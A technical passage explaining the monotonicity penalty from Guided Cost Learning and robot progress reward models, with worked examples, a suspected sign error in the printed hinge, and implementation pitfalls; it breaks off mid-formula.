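# Requiring learned rewards to rise along expert demonstrations: how the penalty works, and when it rewards the wrong thing

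## Learned rewards and why they are asked to rise

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, a reward function scores the result, and training adjusts the controller to raise the scores. For many physical tasks, a good scoring function is hard to write by hand. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) reports that its own hand-written function for a robot putting a plate into a dish rack produced a fast, overly aggressive motion that cracked a plate. The alternative is to record an expert doing the task and fit a reward function to the recordings.

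The monotonicity penalty is an extra term in that fitting. It penalizes the learned reward for failing to rise from one step of a recording to the next, on the assumption that an expert gets steadily closer to the goal. There is little direct evidence on the penalty, and most of it comes from the 2016 paper. A much larger, mostly recent literature covers robot progress models, which learn to score how far a task has advanced and often rely on the same assumption.

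### Reward, return and value

Suppose a robot arm has to open a door. The state at each time step consists of the arm's joint angles, the gripper's position, and the angles of the handle and the door. The robot then takes an action, here a set of motor torques. A policy is the rule that picks the action from the state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. A demonstration is a trajectory that an expert produces, for instance by guiding the arm by hand. A rollout is a trajectory that the policy being trained produces.

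A reward assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action. A cost is the negative of a reward, so a cost that falls along a demonstration is equivalent to a reward that rises. Control engineers tend to minimise costs, while reinforcement learning researchers tend to maximise rewards. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount that shrinks each reward for every step of delay. The value of a state is the expected return from following the policy from that state.

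The door example shows how reward differs from value. Suppose the reward is 1 at the step when the door opens and 0 at every step before. Along a good demonstration, the reward stays flat until the end, while the value rises throughout. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the value is about 0.61 at 50 steps before the door opens and about 0.90 at 10 steps before. A reward that is required to rise therefore takes on the shape of a value. This is harmless when the score is only used to rank states, but not when a policy is trained to maximize the sum of the scores over time.

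### Many rewards explain the same demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is close to optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set is large, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, including the expert's. Rescaling a reward does not change which behaviour is optimal. Finally, the same behaviour can be optimal under two rewards that differ by more than scale.

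In the door-opening task, one candidate reward might track the door's angle and another the gripper's position along the handle's arc. If the expert always keeps hold of the handle, both rewards fit the pulling motion equally well. They differ when a robot sweeps its empty gripper through the same arc, but the expert demonstrations never include that motion.

More demonstrations of the same kind do not identify the reward, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves it ambiguous. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) starts from this problem and shows that, when the policy also earns something for staying random, the reward can be recovered up to a constant, but only from demonstrations under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement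 Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how much ambiguity remains under each of the most common models of how an expert behaves.

Designers commonly add constraints or assumptions until the data single out one reward, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). The monotonicity penalty adds one such assumption, a belief about how experts work that does not come from the data. It helps only on tasks where that belief is true.

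### The maximum-entropy model

Real experts are not perfectly optimal, and a method that expects perfection has trouble with noisy recordings. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the problem on a probabilistic footing. In their model, as later work writes it, the expert produces a trajectory $\tau$ with probability

$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp(-c_\theta(\tau)),$$

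where $c_\theta(\tau)$ is the sum of the costs of its steps, $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the cost function, and $Z$ adds up $\exp(-c_\theta)$ over every trajectory that the physics allows, so that the probabilities sum to one. Cheap trajectories are likely and expensive ones are exponentially less so. A trajectory that costs 1 less than another is about 2.7 times as probable, and one that costs 5 less is about 150 times as probable.

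The name comes from the derivation. In a short abstract under the same title, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey consider the distributions over trajectories that match the expert's average counts of certain features, and choose the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond that match. This choice leads to the exponential form. They used the method to learn the route preferences of Pittsburgh taxi drivers from more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces.

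The model rules out the constant reward. That reward would make all trajectories equally probable, so twenty recordings that all end with an open door would be very unlikely. In principle the model also counts against the reward for gripper position, since that reward makes empty-handed sweeps as probable as real openings and the demonstrations contain no sweeps. But this works only if the calculation of $Z$ includes some sweeps.

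Fitting the cost means making the demonstrations as probable as possible, which comes to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_\theta(\tau_i) + \log Z$$

over the $N$ demonstrations $\tau_i$. The first term pushes the cost of the demonstrations down. The second term pushes the cost of everything else up, because $Z$ shrinks only when trajectories become expensive. On a robot nobody can add up all possible trajectories, so sampled ones stand in for them. Each sample carries the weight $\exp(-c_\theta(\tau))/q(\tau)$, with $q$ the probability density of the sampler. A gradient step then lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the samples, most of all for those that the current cost rates as cheap, with a correction for trajectories that the sampler turns out often anyway. Fitting settles when the two pushes cancel.

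A generative adversarial network, used in image generation, trains one network to produce fakes and a second, the discriminator, to tell them from real data. In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) proved that the sample-based version of the maximum-entropy method is equivalent to a particular generative adversarial network, with the cost inside the discriminator and the policy as the generator. A learned cost may therefore use any feature that separates the expert from the sampler, even one that has nothing to do with doors.

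### Overfitting and reward hacking

A learned reward overfits when it relies on incidental features of the demonstrations and so fails on new instances of the task. If the handle is at about the same height in all twenty door recordings, a reward that depends on the gripper's height can fit them well but misjudge a door whose handle is higher or lower. Testing the reward on recordings from other doors will reveal the error, so there is no need to train a policy to find it.

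Reward hacking requires a policy trained on the learned reward. The policy hacks the reward when it scores highly without doing what the designer wanted, because training has found behaviour that the reward overrates. For example, a robot might move its empty gripper along the arc of the handle and still receive the maximum reward.

Overfitting and exploitation can occur separately. A reward may score every fresh demonstration correctly and still give a high score to the empty sweep, because fresh demonstrations are successes too. An overfitted reward may give useless scores at a new door, so that the policy fails without exploiting anything. Exploitation arises when the policy searches for high scores. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), argues that a reward needs higher fidelity when a decision puts more optimisation pressure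 on it. Training a policy on the score exerts far more pressure than picking the best of five finished recordings.

### Guided Cost Learning

In early inverse reinforcement learning, designers built the reward from a handful of features, and the algorithm learned a weight for each. Finn and colleagues give examples from earlier work, such as the distance of the ball to the opponent's elbow in table tennis, and indicators for collisions and for driving on the grass in a highway simulation. Such features contain a lot of knowledge about the task and rule out most absurd rewards before fitting starts, but they take a lot of work to design.

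*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, but according to *Guided Cost Learning*, such networks had so far been applied only to small synthetic problems. Finn, Levine and Abbeel wanted a network that takes the state of a real robot as input, without hand-made features, but this removed the structure those features had supplied. In a simulated peg-insertion task, the cost network had about 16,000 parameters, and the training set held twenty demonstrations, or 2,000 recorded states if each ran for 100 steps, as the controllers did. The usual remedy is to penalise large parameters, but Finn, Levine and Abbeel call this often insufficient here, because different parameters of a network can have drastically different effects on the cost.

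The algorithm alternates between fitting the cost and improving the policy. It starts from a policy that is either random or a rough imitation of the demonstrations. In each round, the robot runs the current policy a few times (five in the simulated comparisons), and the rollouts are added to a pool of samples. The algorithm then updates the cost network with a series of gradient steps on the loss above, each using a small batch of demonstrations and pooled samples, and improves the policy by one step against the new cost. Many earlier methods solved the entire control problem again after every change to the cost, which is impractical for a real arm whose exact dynamics are unknown. Limiting how much the policy can change in one round also keeps it from overfitting to a poor early cost.

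Alternating improves the estimate of $Z$, because the most useful samples for it are trajectories to which the current cost function assigns low cost, and the policy is learning to produce those. It should also give some protection against hacking. If the policy finds the empty-handed sweep, sweeps enter the pool and the next fitting raises their cost, provided the network can tell a sweep from an opening using its inputs.

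The data constrain a neural cost so loosely that Finn and colleagues, when using small batches, had to add the demonstrations to the pool of samples as well. Without this step, the objective can become unbounded, and they found that it frequently does. The network probably keeps lowering the cost of the demonstrations while nothing in the estimate of $Z$ counteracts this.

The loss depends on the total cost of each trajectory, so it constrains how that cost is split between steps only indirectly, through states that several trajectories share. A demonstration can have the right total even if its cost varies wildly from step to step, and a policy has trouble improving against such a cost. *Guided Cost Learning* therefore adds two terms to the loss. The first applies to both demonstrations and samples and penalises abrupt changes in the slope of the cost over time, which the paper treats as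 a frequent symptom of overfitting. The second, the monotonicity penalty, applies only to demonstrations and is meant to make the cost fall, and so the reward rise, with every step.

Finn and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that, in tasks that essentially consist of reaching a target condition or state, demonstrations typically make monotonic progress toward the goal "on some (potentially nonlinear) manifold". The quoted phrase allows for detours. A gripper that first drops to the handle and then swings outward does not approach its final position in a straight line, but it may still move only forward along some curved path through the space of states. They concede that the assumption "does not always hold perfectly" and keep the penalty because it helped on the tasks they tried.

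Taken literally, the assumption that rewards rise along a demonstration is very weak. If a recording never returns to an earlier state, some function rises along it, such as the step count. The penalty constrains the network only because the same network's reward must rise along all the demonstrations at once. Even then, the penalty doesn't determine which rising quantity the network learns.

### From a side term to the whole training signal

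In 2016 the ordering of steps was a minor part of a larger loss, but robotics researchers have since built reward models that get most or all of their supervision from it. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces these models back to early methods that learned how near a state is to the goal. A 2021 method, goal-proximity imitation learning, used elapsed time in a demonstration as a proxy for progress and rewarded the policy for changes in predicted proximity. Rank2Reward (2024) learned from videos by ranking their frames in order of time. More recent systems build on vision-language models, which are large networks trained on images and text. Many of these systems take a video and a written instruction and return a progress score between 0 and 1.

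The labels for such a model can simply be the fraction of the recording completed, so a frame 30 steps into a successful recording of 100 steps gets the label 0.3. These labels are stricter than the 2016 penalty because they fix how much the score should rise at each step, as well as the direction. They also take little effort to produce, since they can be computed from any successful recording. Zhang and colleagues call the use of temporal structure the most common way to produce progress labels without human annotation, but they warn that real progress is uneven, since a robot may spend a long time aligning its gripper and then finish a major subgoal all at once.

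Liang and colleagues survey 114 robot reward methods, not all of which depend on time. Some learn from human grades or from comparisons between attempts, and several add reversed clips, retries or failures to the training data so that the score can also fall. Labels based on time or frame order, they write, "equate achievement with elapsed time". This assumption holds on successful demonstrations, but such labels don't separately mark a robot that goes through the motions without effect, or one that opens a door and lets it fall shut again.

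The two literatures share an assumption, but the survey does not cite *Guided Cost Learning*, and there is no proof that one led to the other. *Guided Cost Learning* compared demonstrations with the policy's own rollouts and refitted the cost after every round. A progress model that has seen only ordered successes lacks that comparison, and if it stays frozen while a policy trains on its score, nothing corrects the score when the policy finds a flaw in it. PROGRESSOR, a 2025 model, is one exception because it keeps refining its estimates online.

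## Checking that the task makes steady progress

In the door example, the value rose throughout the demonstration, while the reward stayed flat until the end. Before using the monotonicity penalty, a designer has to check whether the value rises along demonstrations of the task, and then whether it is acceptable for the learned reward to rise in the same way.

### When value rises and when reward does

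Suppose that every action has exactly one outcome. Let $r_{t+1}$ be the reward for moving from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$, and let $\gamma$ be the discount. The value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows, $V(s_t) = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$. The change in value over one step is therefore

$$V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\,V(s_{t+1}) - r_{t+1}.$$

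Value rises from one step to the next exactly when the reward received between them is smaller than $(1-\gamma)$ times the value at the next step. Each step brings the remaining rewards closer, so they are discounted less, but the reward just received no longer counts towards the value. Wang, Erfani and colleagues (2024) derive this condition in *OIL-AD* for a detector of abnormal behaviour that learns values from recordings such as taxi and ship routes. They assume a stationary environment without random events and show that a constant negative reward per step always meets the condition.

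The table works out three reward schemes for a path with three, two and one steps left.

| Reward scheme | Value with 3, 2, 1 steps left | Reward for each of these steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on arrival, discount 0.9 | 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Cost of 1 per step, no discount | −3, −2, −1 | −1, −1, −1 |
| +1 per step, no discount | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

In the first row, the value rises only because of the discount; without it, the value would be 1 in all three states. In the second row, the value rises because fewer negative rewards remain. In the third row, it falls because less reward remains to be collected. That episode lasts a fixed number of steps, since otherwise the best policy would be to never arrive. The reward does not rise at every step in any of the three rows.

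Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, assume that the true reward is always above some positive constant, and write that this "suggests" that value rises along an optimal path. The third row is a counterexample, since its reward is always 1 and its value falls. It fits their formal setting, which has a finite horizon. The values still fall with a discount of 0.9, from 2.71 to 1.9 to 1. With positive rewards, value rises only if enough reward lies ahead. For example, if a task gave a reward of 1 per step on the way to the goal and 2 per step forever after, the value at a discount of 0.9 would be 18.1 two steps before the goal, 19 one step before it and 20 at the goal.

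The error doesn't affect Rank2Reward's training procedure, which compares the order of video frames and never uses the sign of the true reward. But a user can't expect value to rise just because rewards are positive, and needs a reason that comes from the task. Yang and colleagues accurately describe their learned score as more like a value function than a sparse reward.

The true reward in the second row is −1 at every step, so a penalty that requires the reward itself to rise penalizes the correct answer throughout. With enough weight on the penalty, the fit moves to functions that do rise along the demonstrations, such as minus the number of steps left, which is exactly the value in the second row. In that case, the learned reward has become a value, and one way to train a policy on it is potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in a score.

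Some recent robot systems learn an explicit value function instead. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. Its training reward comes from a label for whether the whole episode succeeded. The reward is defined so that the value equals minus the number of steps left until success, or a large negative number if the episode fails. Because task lengths vary widely, the system scales each task's values by the length of its longest episode. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) uses a reward of −1 per step until the goal is satisfied and 0 afterwards, and trains a model to predict the number of steps left. Both systems keep the flat per-step reward separate from the value, which rises as the robot nears success.

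### Chance and estimation error

In a random environment, value can fall even when the agent acts optimally. *A Value Function Space Approach for Hierarchical Planning with Signal Temporal Logic* (2024) proves that, if reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and there is no discount, the optimal value of a state is the probability of reaching the goal from it. Suppose a robot carrying a wet cup has a 0.9 probability of success. If the cup slips and rolls to a place where that probability is only 0.4, the value drops by 0.5 even though the robot acted optimally.

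Before the goal is reached, the value in this setting equals the average of the values that can follow, so if it can rise, it can also fall. Demonstrations show too few of these drops because people tend to keep the recordings that ended well.

A learned value may also fall where the true value rises. According to *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (2026), the optimal value for a given goal never falls along an optimal path. The paper measures how often a learned value does fall on five expert trajectories through a large simulated maze. With a reward only at the goal, the learned value fell on a large share of steps even when the estimates contained little noise, and that share grew with the noise and with the length of the task. A dip in a learned value is therefore weak evidence that the task itself goes backwards, and the recordings are a better place to check.

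### Tasks that break the assumption

Finn and colleagues describe the penalty as "more specific to one-shot episodic tasks", which the robot attempts once, from a start to a definite end. Even many of these tasks contain stretches without steady progress.

Detours are the mildest case, because value still rises along a detour that the task requires. Yang and colleagues trained their ranking score on twenty demonstrations in a maze with two walls, where the expert starts at the top left and has to reach the bottom right. The score ordered the states along the demonstrations correctly, but it gave spuriously high values to regions the expert had never visited, so moving greedily toward higher scores did not necessarily lead to the goal.

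The requirement that the score rise is harder to meet when a task repeats the same motion. When a robot wipes a table, the sponge keeps returning to the left edge. A network that receives only the arm's pose must give the same score each time, so the score cannot rise from one stroke to the next, however heavy the penalty. It could rise if the input also included how much dirt was left.

*ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in current progress models. It assembled 24 manipulation tasks in which the current frame does not reveal how much of the task the robot has completed. In one, the robot presses the same button eight times, so true progress rises in steps, but the model they plot gave almost the same score to presses far apart in the sequence. In another, the robot moves blocks to a mat and back again, so similar frames occur at very different points in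 the task. Even models that could read the whole history lost track of progress. In their survey of the field, Zhang and colleagues describe progress as a hidden state that depends on earlier actions, completed subgoals and whether the robot has undone previous work.

Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case of the same problem in *Rethink Before You Execute*. They took demonstrations of a robot picking up drinks, on which their progress monitor normally trained well, and appended a reversed copy to each one. Every frame then appeared twice, with two time labels that added up to one, such as 0.2 and 0.8. The trained monitor's predictions showed no correlation with the labels. Ye and colleagues conclude that time labels are valid only if the scene at each moment can be distinguished from the scene at every other moment. A robot that opens a drawer, takes something out and closes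 the drawer produces a similar sequence without any artificial reversal.

Some tasks consist of holding a state steady. A robot that balances a pole has no later state to reach, and a natural reward is the same for every second the pole stays up. With a fixed time limit, this task falls under the third row of the table, so value falls along even a perfect demonstration. Tasks that do end can also include shorter holding phases. In the almond-pouring task of Finn and colleagues, the robot has to keep the cup upright until it reaches the target cup, and only then tip it. A score based on the cup's tilt would stay constant for most of the motion, though one based on the distance to the target could rise.

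A task makes no progress during pauses and stalls. *Event2Reward* (2026) gives the example of a robot moving objects into a white box. A fork stays on the table for 26.4 seconds while the robot repeatedly tries to grasp it, and by the end of the recording everything is in the box. A strict penalty requires the reward to rise throughout the failed attempts. Because the arm keeps moving, the network can tie the rise to the arm's movement, which has nothing to do with the fork's position.

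Mistakes followed by recovery are worse, because the correct score goes down. *UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that smooths a garment, loses its grip and wrinkles the cloth again, while labels based on elapsed time keep rising. The method corrects such labels by averaging the times at which similar-looking frames occur in other recordings. In 150 recordings of cloth folding, the corrected score fell over the next 1.7 seconds or so for 13.4% of frames. There is no ground truth to check this estimate against, and frames that look similar may differ in actual progress. The corrected score still correlated at 0.98 with elapsed time, partly because the method limits how far it can move any label. Progress can therefore follow elapsed time almost perfectly over a whole recording and still include many short setbacks.

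### How often demonstrations contain setbacks

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReSTEP, a dataset of about 15.7 hours of robot operation in two logistics tasks. In the parcel task, a robot centres a package if necessary, flips it so that the label faces up, pushes it away and returns to its starting pose. In the bottle task, it picks up a medicine bottle, turns it until a camera can see the QR code, puts it in a basket and resets. Annotations mark the stages of each episode and the frames in which something goes wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object, so the mistakes can be counted.

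| Source | Episodes | Frames | Episodes with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels, expert | 1,953 | 793,632 | 18 (0.9%) |
| Bottles, expert | 959 | 657,159 | 66 (6.9%) |
| Bottles, policy with human corrections | 244 | 241,599 | 179 (73%) |
| Total | 3,156 | 1,692,390 | 263 (8.3%) |

The bottle task contains 400 error intervals covering 22,002 frames, about 2.4% of its recording. At 30 frames per second, the average interval lasts 1.8 seconds. The parcel task has only 18 intervals covering 461 frames, or 0.06%. The error rates differ by a factor of about 40 even though the robot and the kind of annotation are the same, so the rate on one task is a poor guide to the rate on a new one.

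Every episode in ReSTEP ends in success, so the common practice of keeping only successful recordings would keep all 263 episodes with mistakes. This filter removes only recordings where the robot never recovers the progress it lost, like the examples in Event2Reward where a pot falls behind the stove and stays there.

How the episodes were recorded matters as much as the task. In the last group of bottle episodes, a policy acted on its own and an operator corrected it when needed. Nearly three quarters of these episodes contain a mistake. They are useful training data because they show recoveries, but they fit the assumption of steady expert progress much less well than the teleoperated demonstrations do. The error labels also leave out hesitation and slow alignment, so the true share of frames without progress is probably higher than the labels indicate.

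Wang and colleagues turn the annotations into progress targets that can fall, and train a progress estimator called REMORA on them. Within a stage, the target normally rises in a straight line. During an error it falls as fast as it had been rising, or more slowly if it would otherwise go below zero. Afterwards it rises at a new rate, set so that it reaches the stage's final value by the time the stage ends. If the target is at 0.5 and has been rising by 0.002 per frame, an error of 55 frames lowers it to 0.39. These targets are a convention, since an empty grasp may waste time without undoing any progress. A strict monotonicity penalty would push the score up over the same 55 frames.

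### Whole task, within stages, or not at all

These findings suggest a sequence of checks. None of the works above gives a threshold for the number of setbacks, so the third check needs judgement.

1. The designer asks whether the task has an end. If success means keeping something as it is for as long as possible, the penalty does not belong in the loss. If a holding phase is part of a longer task, the designer can exempt that phase.
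2. The next check concerns the inputs of the learned reward. The designer looks for moments in the same demonstration that have nearly the same inputs but differ in how much work is done. An extra input, such as the number of completed strokes, may separate them. If no such input is available, the task needs dividing into stages.
3. The designer then watches a sample of the demonstrations and marks stalls, mistakes and recoveries. If these are rare, as in the parcel task, it is enough to leave the marked steps out of the penalty.

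If a task passes all three checks, as placing a plate in a rack does, the designer can apply the penalty over the whole recording. The designer still has to treat the learned reward as something close to a value.

If a task repeats a motion or returns to an earlier position, the penalty can be applied within each stage separately. It then compares only neighbouring steps of the same stage, so the score can drop without penalty when a new stage begins. The network should also receive the stage as an input. Otherwise, the penalty would require scores to rise from left to right during one wiping stroke and from right to left during the stroke back, over the same positions.

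The evidence for working in stages comes from progress models. Ye and colleagues recommend labelling each phase of a periodic task separately from 0 to 1, but leave this to future work. On the 24 manipulation tasks, Zhang and colleagues replaced the overall instruction with one for the current subtask. The average errors of five models, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 15.6–31.0 to 3.4–6.7. Part of the gain came from setting the boundaries by hand and placing each subtask at its true position on the scale. When each model had to continue from its own previous estimate, its error fell by 7% to 70%. Even then, the rank correlation with time rose from 0.53–0.74 to at least 0.89 for every model. That is encouraging for a penalty that depends only on order, though the hand-set boundaries also helped keep the subtasks in sequence. Neither paper tests a stage-wise version of the 2016 penalty.

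If nobody can tell where one stage ends and the next begins, or if excluding mistakes would leave little of the recordings, the designer should drop the penalty and use labels whose values can decrease, as ReSTEP does.

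## Writing the ordering penalty

Once a task passes these checks, the designer still has to turn "the reward should rise" into a formula that training can minimise. The formula in *Guided Cost Learning* needs careful reading before anyone copies it because, as printed, it lets the cost rise at every step of a demonstration.

### The full loss

Finn and colleagues learn a cost, so their penalties ask for a falling cost instead of a rising reward. They add two terms to the maximum-entropy loss. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{IRL}}$ stands for that loss, the whole objective can take the form

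$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{IRL}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda_{\text{mono}}}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_{\text{mono}}(\tau_i) + \lambda_{\text{lcr}}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_{\text{lcr}}(\tau_i) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} g_{\text{lcr}}(\tau_j)\right],$$

with $N$ demonstrations $\tau_i$ and $M$ samples $\tau_j$. The term $g_{\text{mono}}$ is the monotonicity penalty, $g_{\text{lcr}}$ is the smoothness term (the letters stand for "local constant rate"), and each $\lambda$ is a weight. The paper gives formulas for the two terms but no weights, and it leaves open whether to sum or average over trajectories. Averaging has the advantage that the weights keep their meaning as the pool of samples grows from round to round.

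Let $c_t$ be the learned cost of the state at step $t$. The printed monotonicity penalty is

$$g_{\text{mono}}(\tau) = \sum_t \left[\max(0,\; c_t - c_{t-1} - 1)\right]^2.$$

The function $\max(0, z)$ is called a hinge. It is zero when $z$ is negative and equals $z$ otherwise. Because the penalty squares each hinge term, one large violation adds more to the loss than several small ones with the same sum.

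The smoothness term is

$$g_{\text{lcr}}(\tau) = \sum_t \left[(c_{t+1} - c_t) - (c_t - c_{t-1})\right]^2.$$

The expression in brackets is the change in cost over one step minus the change over the step before. It is zero whenever the cost follows a straight line over time, whether that line falls, rises or stays level.

The hinge applies only to demonstrations because a rollout may be a failed attempt, and a rising reward along a failed attempt would encourage the policy to repeat it. The smoothness term does not depend on whether the attempt succeeded, so it can apply to both demonstrations and rollouts.

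### The sign of the margin

The hinge as printed is zero unless the cost rises by more than 1 in a single step, although Finn and colleagues say the term encourages the cost "to decrease strictly monotonically in time". If the cost rises by exactly 1 at every step of a 100-step demonstration, it ends 99 higher than it started, and the hinge adds nothing to the loss. The smoothness term also adds nothing, because the slope is constant.

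It helps to write the hinge with an adjustable margin $m$:

$$g_m(\tau) = \sum_t \left[\max(0,\; c_t - c_{t-1} + m)\right]^2.$$

The margin $m$ is the smallest fall in cost per step, and so the smallest rise in reward, that avoids the penalty. With $m = 1$, the penalty is zero only if the cost falls by at least 1 at every step, which fits the description in the text. With $m = 0$, the penalty is zero as long as the cost never rises. The printed formula has $m = -1$, which allows the cost to rise by up to 1 per step without penalty.

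A sign error is the simplest explanation, since a deliberate tolerance would contradict the sentence that introduces the formula. The HTML version generated from Finn and colleagues' LaTeX source has the same −1, so the PDF conversion did not cause it.

Which sign the original 2016 experiments used is unconfirmed without their code. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016) links to code for later simulated experiments that build on guided cost learning, but that code was not available for checking, and the reward objective printed in that paper contains neither penalty. If the original experiments used the sign printed in *Guided Cost Learning*, the improvement credited there to this term came from suppressing large upward jumps, and is little evidence that a steadily falling cost helps.

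Existing implementations don't help settle this point. MITRE's *Module ilpyt.agents.gcl_agent*, part of an imitation learning library from a US research organisation, copies the −1 from the paper. It gives both penalties a weight of 1 but leaves them off by default. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.reward_model.guided_cost_reward_model*, from a reinforcement learning library, implements the maximum-entropy loss but neither penalty. A designer who uses either library's default settings therefore trains without a monotonicity penalty. If switched on, MITRE's version does not penalise a slowly rising cost.

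### A worked example

A five-step demonstration might have learned costs of 10, 9, 9.5, 8 and 8. The cost falls overall, but it rises from the second step to the third and stays the same over the last two.

| Step | Change in cost | Printed hinge ($m=-1$) | Zero margin ($m=0$) | Strict hinge ($m=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 → 9 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 → 9.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 9.5 → 8 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
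| 8 → 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 0 | 0.25 | 3.25 |

The printed hinge gives 0, and its gradient is also zero. Training proceeds exactly as it would without the penalty.

With a zero margin, the total of 0.25 comes entirely from the rise in the middle, and the stall at the end produces no gradient. A gradient step lowers the 9.5 and raises the 9 before it by the same amount. If nothing else changed the costs, repeated steps would bring both to 9.25.

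The strict hinge gives 3.25. It raises the 9 and lowers the 9.5 three times as strongly as the zero-margin hinge does, and it keeps changing them until the later cost is 1 below the earlier one. It also separates the two final costs by raising the earlier 8 and lowering the later one.

For the smoothness term, the changes in slope are 1.5, −2 and 1.5, and their squares add up to 8.5. A gradient step changes the 9.5 most, lowering it, and raises the costs on either side. The same costs in reverse order, 8, 8, 9.5, 9 and 10, also give 8.5. The smoothness term therefore can't replace the hinge, since it doesn't depend on which end of the recording is the goal.

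Both penalties can reach zero without changing the total cost of the demonstration. The five costs add up to 44.5, and so do 10.9, 9.9, 8.9, 7.9 and 6.9, which fall by exactly 1 per step, so the first term of the maximum-entropy loss is the same for both sequences. The penalties still affect the second term, $\log Z$, because the sampled trajectories pass through some of the same states.

### Details that change the result

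The hinge compares neighbouring steps, so the code has to pair each step with the one that follows it. MITRE's function takes a batch of expert states and treats each row as the step after the row above it. This works if the batch holds one recording in order. If it joins two recordings, the cost jumps from low at the end of one to high at the start of the next. For a jump from 5 to 50, the printed hinge adds 44 squared, or 1,936, to the loss. The penalty would then come mostly from the joins between recordings, where the expert did nothing wrong.

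The loops in MITRE's code also stop one step early. In the worked example they would skip the final stall, so a strict hinge would give 2.25 instead of 3.25, and the smoothness term would be 6.25 instead of 8.5. In a demonstration of a hundred steps, leaving one out changes the total little, but the missing step is the one on which the robot reaches the goal.

Batch length also affects the balance between the terms, because the same code averages the maximum-entropy loss over steps but sums the penalties. Doubling the batch length roughly doubles the penalties and leaves the rest of the loss about the same, so the effect of a weight of 1 depends on the batch length.

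Finally, the designer has to decide which part of the cost should fall. In *Guided Cost Learning*, the cost of a step is a learned function of the state plus a fixed term for motor torque. The printed penalties refer only to the state, but MITRE's code applies them to a cost that takes both state and action as input. If that cost includes a torque term, an expert who brakes hard just before contact may raise the cost, and the penalty will then penalize good technique. Applying the hinge to the state part alone avoids this.

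### Ranking pairs of frames

In the ranking part of Rank2Reward, Yang and colleagues train a network $u$ to score each video frame, and the only labels are which of two frames came later.

They use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. For frames $i$ and $j$ of the same recording, the model's probability that $i$ is the later one is

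$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i} + e^{u_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}.$$

The loss is the average of $-\log P(i \succ j)$ over pairs in which frame $i$ came later than frame $j$. The paper's numbered training objective has this form and is the one to implement. An earlier formula, where the paper introduces the Bradley-Terry model, swaps the two frames and would give the higher probability to the frame with the lower score.

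Training draws two frames from one recording. The network scores each frame separately, and a gradient step raises the later frame's score and lowers the earlier one's. If the later frame scores 3 points higher, the loss is 0.05 and the step is tiny. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.31 if the later frame scores 1 point lower.

With negative costs as scores, the ranking loss averages 0.37 over the ten pairs in the five-step example. The pair 9 and 9.5 contributes 0.97 to the sum and the pair 8 and 8 contributes 0.69, together about 45% of the total. These are also the two steps that the strict hinge penalises. Ranking also compares distant frames directly, such as the first and the last, whereas the hinge relies on a chain of neighbours.

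Once every pair is in the right order, doubling all the scores lowers the ranking loss further, so the scale of the scores depends on how long training runs and on any other limits on the network. Conflicting pairs, such as two states that appear in opposite orders in different recordings, also limit the scores' growth.

To get a progress score between 0 and 1, Yang and colleagues set the starting frame's score to 0 and compute the probability that a given frame comes later than the start, $1/(1+e^{-u})$, where $u$ is the given frame's score. This gives 0.5 at the start. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so it doesn't force the starting score to be 0, and an implementer may have to subtract the starting score from every frame's score. The conversion also compresses high scores. A score of 5 becomes 0.993 and a score of 10 becomes 0.99995, so late progress can become almost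 invisible even though the ranking is correct.

### Predicting time

A model can also learn the time itself. In the simplest version, a frame at step $t$ of a recording with $T$ frames gets the label $y_t = (t-1)/(T-1)$, and the network's score $p(o_t)$ for that frame $o_t$ minimises the squared error

$$\left(p(o_t) - y_t\right)^2.$$

Every frame now has its own target value, so a score that rises in the right order but too early still incurs a loss.

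Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, predict the distance between two frames instead. For frames $u$ and $v$ of the same recording, here standing for positions in time, the label is

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v-u}{T-1},$$

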